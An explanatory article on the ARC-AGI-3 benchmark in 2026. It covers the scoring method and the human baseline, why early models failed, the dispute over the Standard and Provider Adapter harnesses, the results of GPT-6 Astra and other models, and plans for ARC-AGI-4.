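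LessWrong user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that squaring makes the score informative mainly when a model is already close to human performance. Low scores are indeed hard to interpret. In a five-level game, an agent that completes every level with four times the human number of actions scores 6.25%. An agent that matches the human number of actions on level 1 and then gets stuck scores 6.7%, although it has learned much less about the game. The difference shows only in the scores for individual levels.

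momom2 also complains that the limit on level scores prevents the test from measuring performance above the human level. The Foundation wanted to keep one accidental shortcut from dominating the result. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a loophole that takes two, the squared ratio is 100, enough to swamp every other level. Some limit is therefore reasonable, but it leaves the score unable to rank agents that all beat the baseline comfortably. *VISTA* deals with this by reporting the total number of actions as well.

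### The human baseline

The Foundation set the baseline by testing members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026, reports 458 participants, which a later post rounds to about 500. The pay and the 90-minute sessions were much the same as in the ARC-AGI-2 study, with a $5 reward for each game completed. Each person attempted about nine games, once each. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation revised or dropped any game that fewer than two of them completed.

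When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions by any tester. Critics objected that this compared models with one of the best players. The Foundation also found that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out an efficient solution, however well the player did afterwards. In April it changed the baseline to the median number of actions among testers who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle counts when the number of those testers is even. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, because people who easily beat the baseline on most levels could still end up below 100% after one weak level. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. A passage in the revised paper still describes the second-best player as the baseline.

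The new baseline is more typical of human play on levels that most people finish. If ten people complete a level, the baseline is now the sixth-best result. If only two or three complete it, the median under this rule is still the second-best result, so the change makes no difference on the levels that fewest people finish. These tend to be the late levels, which have the most weight. Their baseline depends on one person's play, which supports momom2's complaint that it is noisy.

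### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported at launch that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned that these figures measure different things. The AI figure is an RHAE score, which depends on the number of actions, while the human figure means that at least two people completed each game, however many actions they took.

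In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The share is probably lower for the hidden games, which are harder.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48% on the scale used for AI models. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because its own models had done badly on the test, but the estimate fits the published results. People who get stuck lose the later levels, which carry the most weight, and many who finish a level need more actions than the median. momom2 had earlier estimated 40 to 80% from the paper's charts.

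The testers could probably have done better with more patience. The Foundation designed the games to take up to about 20 minutes, but half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes. The $5 reward encouraged people to finish games, but they got no bonus for using few actions. Models have no incentive to use few actions either, since nobody tells them how the test is scored.

At launch, the choice of human figure for comparison hardly affected the conclusion, because models scored below 1% and the average person was far ahead on either measure. The choice matters much more for scores in the middle of the range. By OpenAI's estimate, a model that scores 50% on the public games has already matched the average tester, although the score makes it look only halfway to human performance. To score 100%, a model must complete every level of every game about as efficiently as the typical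 person who completed that level, which is well beyond what most testers managed.

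## ARC-AGI-3 results in 2026: from under 1% to 100%, and the dispute over harnesses

The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. By mid-November the best score on the semi-private games was 100%. Models improved a great deal in those eight months, but the Foundation also began to test them with a second harness. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. In September one model scored 63% with one harness and almost 100% with the other, starting an argument about which score to believe.

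### Why the early models failed

The Foundation keeps a replay of every test run, along with any reasoning the model returns. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in May 2026, examines 160 runs of the public games by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private set. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

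The most common error was noticing what an action did without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another applied the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for games from their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook the symbol-matching game ls20 for the brick-breaking game Breakout and spent its moves testing rules that didn't apply.

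Sometimes a model won a level despite misinterpreting how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions while treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. Level 2 required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without committing to it. In ar25, it noticed that objects moved as mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct because the model returned no reasoning in the standard test, so the Foundation reran it in a mode that prompts for explanations.

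### The case against special harnesses

The Foundation had chosen a plain harness without tools. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defended this choice by reporting that a handcrafted harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

Developers who know what the games look like can build part of the solution into the harness, for example by writing code that picks out objects or searches a map. The score then partly measures the developers' understanding of the games, which is the problem Chollet had seen in chess programs. One model's results on two games show that a near-perfect score on one game can be a poor predictor of the score on another, but they can't establish how well harnesses carry over in general.

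This argument applies to software written with the games in mind. In July, OpenAI raised the separate problem that a plain harness can hold a model back.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8% on 9 July. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July and finished five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort, one step below the setting used for the model's best ARC-AGI-2 score.

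Five days later, OpenAI published an explanation for Sol's low score. The official harness worked like this:

1. The model received the current grid as text, reasoned privately, and chose an action, sometimes with a brief note.
2. The harness then discarded the private reasoning. On the next move, the model could see its past actions and notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh.
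3. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids. After a few dozen actions, the model's first moves were no longer in the record, often before the model had learned the game.

OpenAI changed the second and third steps with settings that any user of its API can turn on. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so a plan it makes on one move is still there on the next. "Compaction" replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, so the model can keep what it learned from moves it no longer sees in full. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gave no separate scores for the two settings.

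OpenAI argued that its models should be tested this way because it trains them to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but neither setting contains any information about the games, and a player that keeps forgetting its plans would understandably do badly. The finding also casts some doubt on the Foundation's diagnosis of GPT-5.5, because a model that can't see its earlier reasoning might well keep reopening questions it had already settled.

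OpenAI's claim to have overtaken Anthropic was weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden games, which are harder. If Sol had gained in the same proportion on the hidden games, it would have scored about 22%.

Chollet replied that general-purpose API settings are fair if they are available to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but that harnesses are unfair if they were built to solve the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted that companies' different settings could make comparisons uneven, but thought this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The earlier comparison may have been uneven too. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether the Foundation had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's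 already offered.

Meanwhile, more elaborate harnesses had scored close to 100% on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Schema, a harness in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They report 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Opus 5 cleared every level with NVIDIA's harness, AVO.

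These results aren't comparable with scores on the hidden games, because the public games are easier and developers can study them while building a harness. The teams also reported the scores themselves, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that the Foundation can't vouch for such figures. For Schema, Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80% with another model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result. But Sol scored only 13.3% on the same games with the official harness, so easier games can't account for most of the difference.

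### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September, the Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The new Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features to keep hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise long histories. For Astra, these were the two features OpenAI had recommended in July.

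ARC Prize published results on the semi-private games for six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each full run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
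| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With no reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, which was 34 points higher than Astra scored with maximum effort and the Standard harness. This suggests that keeping hidden reasoning explains only part of the adapter's gain, because with reasoning turned off there should have been little or none to keep. Much of the gain probably comes from how the adapter handles long histories.

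Oddly, Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because the harness deletes a model's private reasoning, including any plans it made there, and a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes.

The 99.9% run was also cheaper, averaging about $342 per game over the 55 semi-private games, compared with $475 for the best Standard run. Human testers received an attendance fee of about $13 per game they tried. The Foundation also estimates a human cost of 0.067 cents per game by pricing the brain's energy use as household electricity. That is hardly a fair comparison, because a commercial model's price covers much more than electricity.

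OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Astra got that score with retained reasoning, but news coverage widely compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison at launch, later pointed out that the like-for-like scores, both from the Standard harness, were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Astra was also far ahead with retained reasoning, since it scored 99.9% on the hidden games and Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public ones.

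### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline (a successful first-time player) on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The ARC-AGI-3 score reflects little of this margin because level scores are capped.

Before the launch, the Foundation expected even an AI system that could finish the games to need many more actions than a person, and it thought action efficiency would continue to separate the two. ARC Prize now says this holds for brute-force programs, but that frontier models show a more all-or-nothing pattern. Once a model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

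Some of Astra's advantage may come from the test conditions, which gave people no reward for using fewer moves. Many people also find it easier to try something than to think it through. But the result shows that Astra did not succeed by trying things at random.

Astra's notes partly show how it did so well. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they worked and what to do next. In s5i5, where the player adjusts the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", with the first number in each step standing for a colour. It also recorded the coordinates of the control for each operation. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation in July, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder, but the Foundation found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

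When the Foundation let Astra write and run code in another harness, PRO-LONG, the model built software for individual games. For the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened in the game. The human testers had no such tools, so the Foundation treats these runs as evidence about the model and its tools together.

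Marcus (2026), who had argued for nearly a decade that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomed the notation in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked. Results on the games can't show how robust it is, because the games' rules never change at random and every level has a definite solution. A compact set of rules may be much less useful where rules do change at random and problems have no definite solution.

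### Scores with each harness by November

The Foundation's policy is now to report the two harnesses separately and label each result, as ARC Prize explains. The leading models had these scores on the hidden games:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
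| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The November Standard scores and Argon's come from Faisal. The Provider Adapter scores for Fable 5.2 and Carbon come from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't name the harness. Fable's 97.7% can't be its Standard score, and the list gives Provider Adapter scores for the other models in the table, so Carbon's figure is very probably a Provider Adapter score too.

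The models' ranking depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness and about two points lower with the Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness gives every model the same information and the same means of remembering it, so a company can't gain an edge by building better memory features into its API. The notes can also be inspected, whereas even the Foundation can't read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. The Foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where the model itself has to decide what to write down.

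The best argument for the Provider Adapter is that the human testers, though they had no scratch pad, could remember their plans from one move to the next. A model in the Standard harness loses its plans after every move, which makes its score hard to compare with a human baseline. The Provider Adapter removes most of this handicap without giving the model any knowledge of the games, and it is closer to how people use these models in practice. The Next Web objects that the 99.9% score belongs to "an assembled system" while OpenAI sells a model, but it acknowledges that any developer can use the same features.

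ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game from few actions, and the Provider Adapter scores are therefore the better evidence of that. Argon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can all do this almost perfectly when they keep their earlier reasoning. Their Standard scores, which range from 50% to 81%, mainly show how well each model copes when it has to rely on its own notes, which is a useful skill but not one that people needed in order to play the games.

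ARC-AGI-3 also still distinguishes among weaker models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar ARC-AGI-2 scores, 83.9% and 81.7%, but ARC Prize lists them at 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't name the harness, so some of that gap could come from different test conditions, but it is large enough to show that skill at grid puzzles doesn't guarantee success in the games.

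### The ARC-AGI-3 competition and plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize 2026 had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, in which programs played the private games offline. Tufa Labs led at the end of June with The Duck, a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The lab won the first of two mid-competition prizes, worth $37,500 according to ARC Prize, and then the final competition, with 72.56%. Fields Model, which won the ARC-AGI-2 track, came second, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, Faisal reports.

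Tufa Labs' program scored slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did with the Standard harness, even though the program couldn't call a commercial model. But entrants could build their own harnesses, as the Duck shows, and the private games are a different set, so the result doesn't mean that Tufa Labs had the better model. The first prize for papers also went to work on harnesses. Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model the complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code. July's official harness had deleted the oldest part of the record.

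OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described GPT-6 Astra as AGI. The Foundation disagreed. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures, but it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In September, ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but said the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. A system that learns such games as efficiently as people do may not learn every other skill as efficiently.

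The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the organisers think that frontier models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, which they think drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3. The new test is meant to measure what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.
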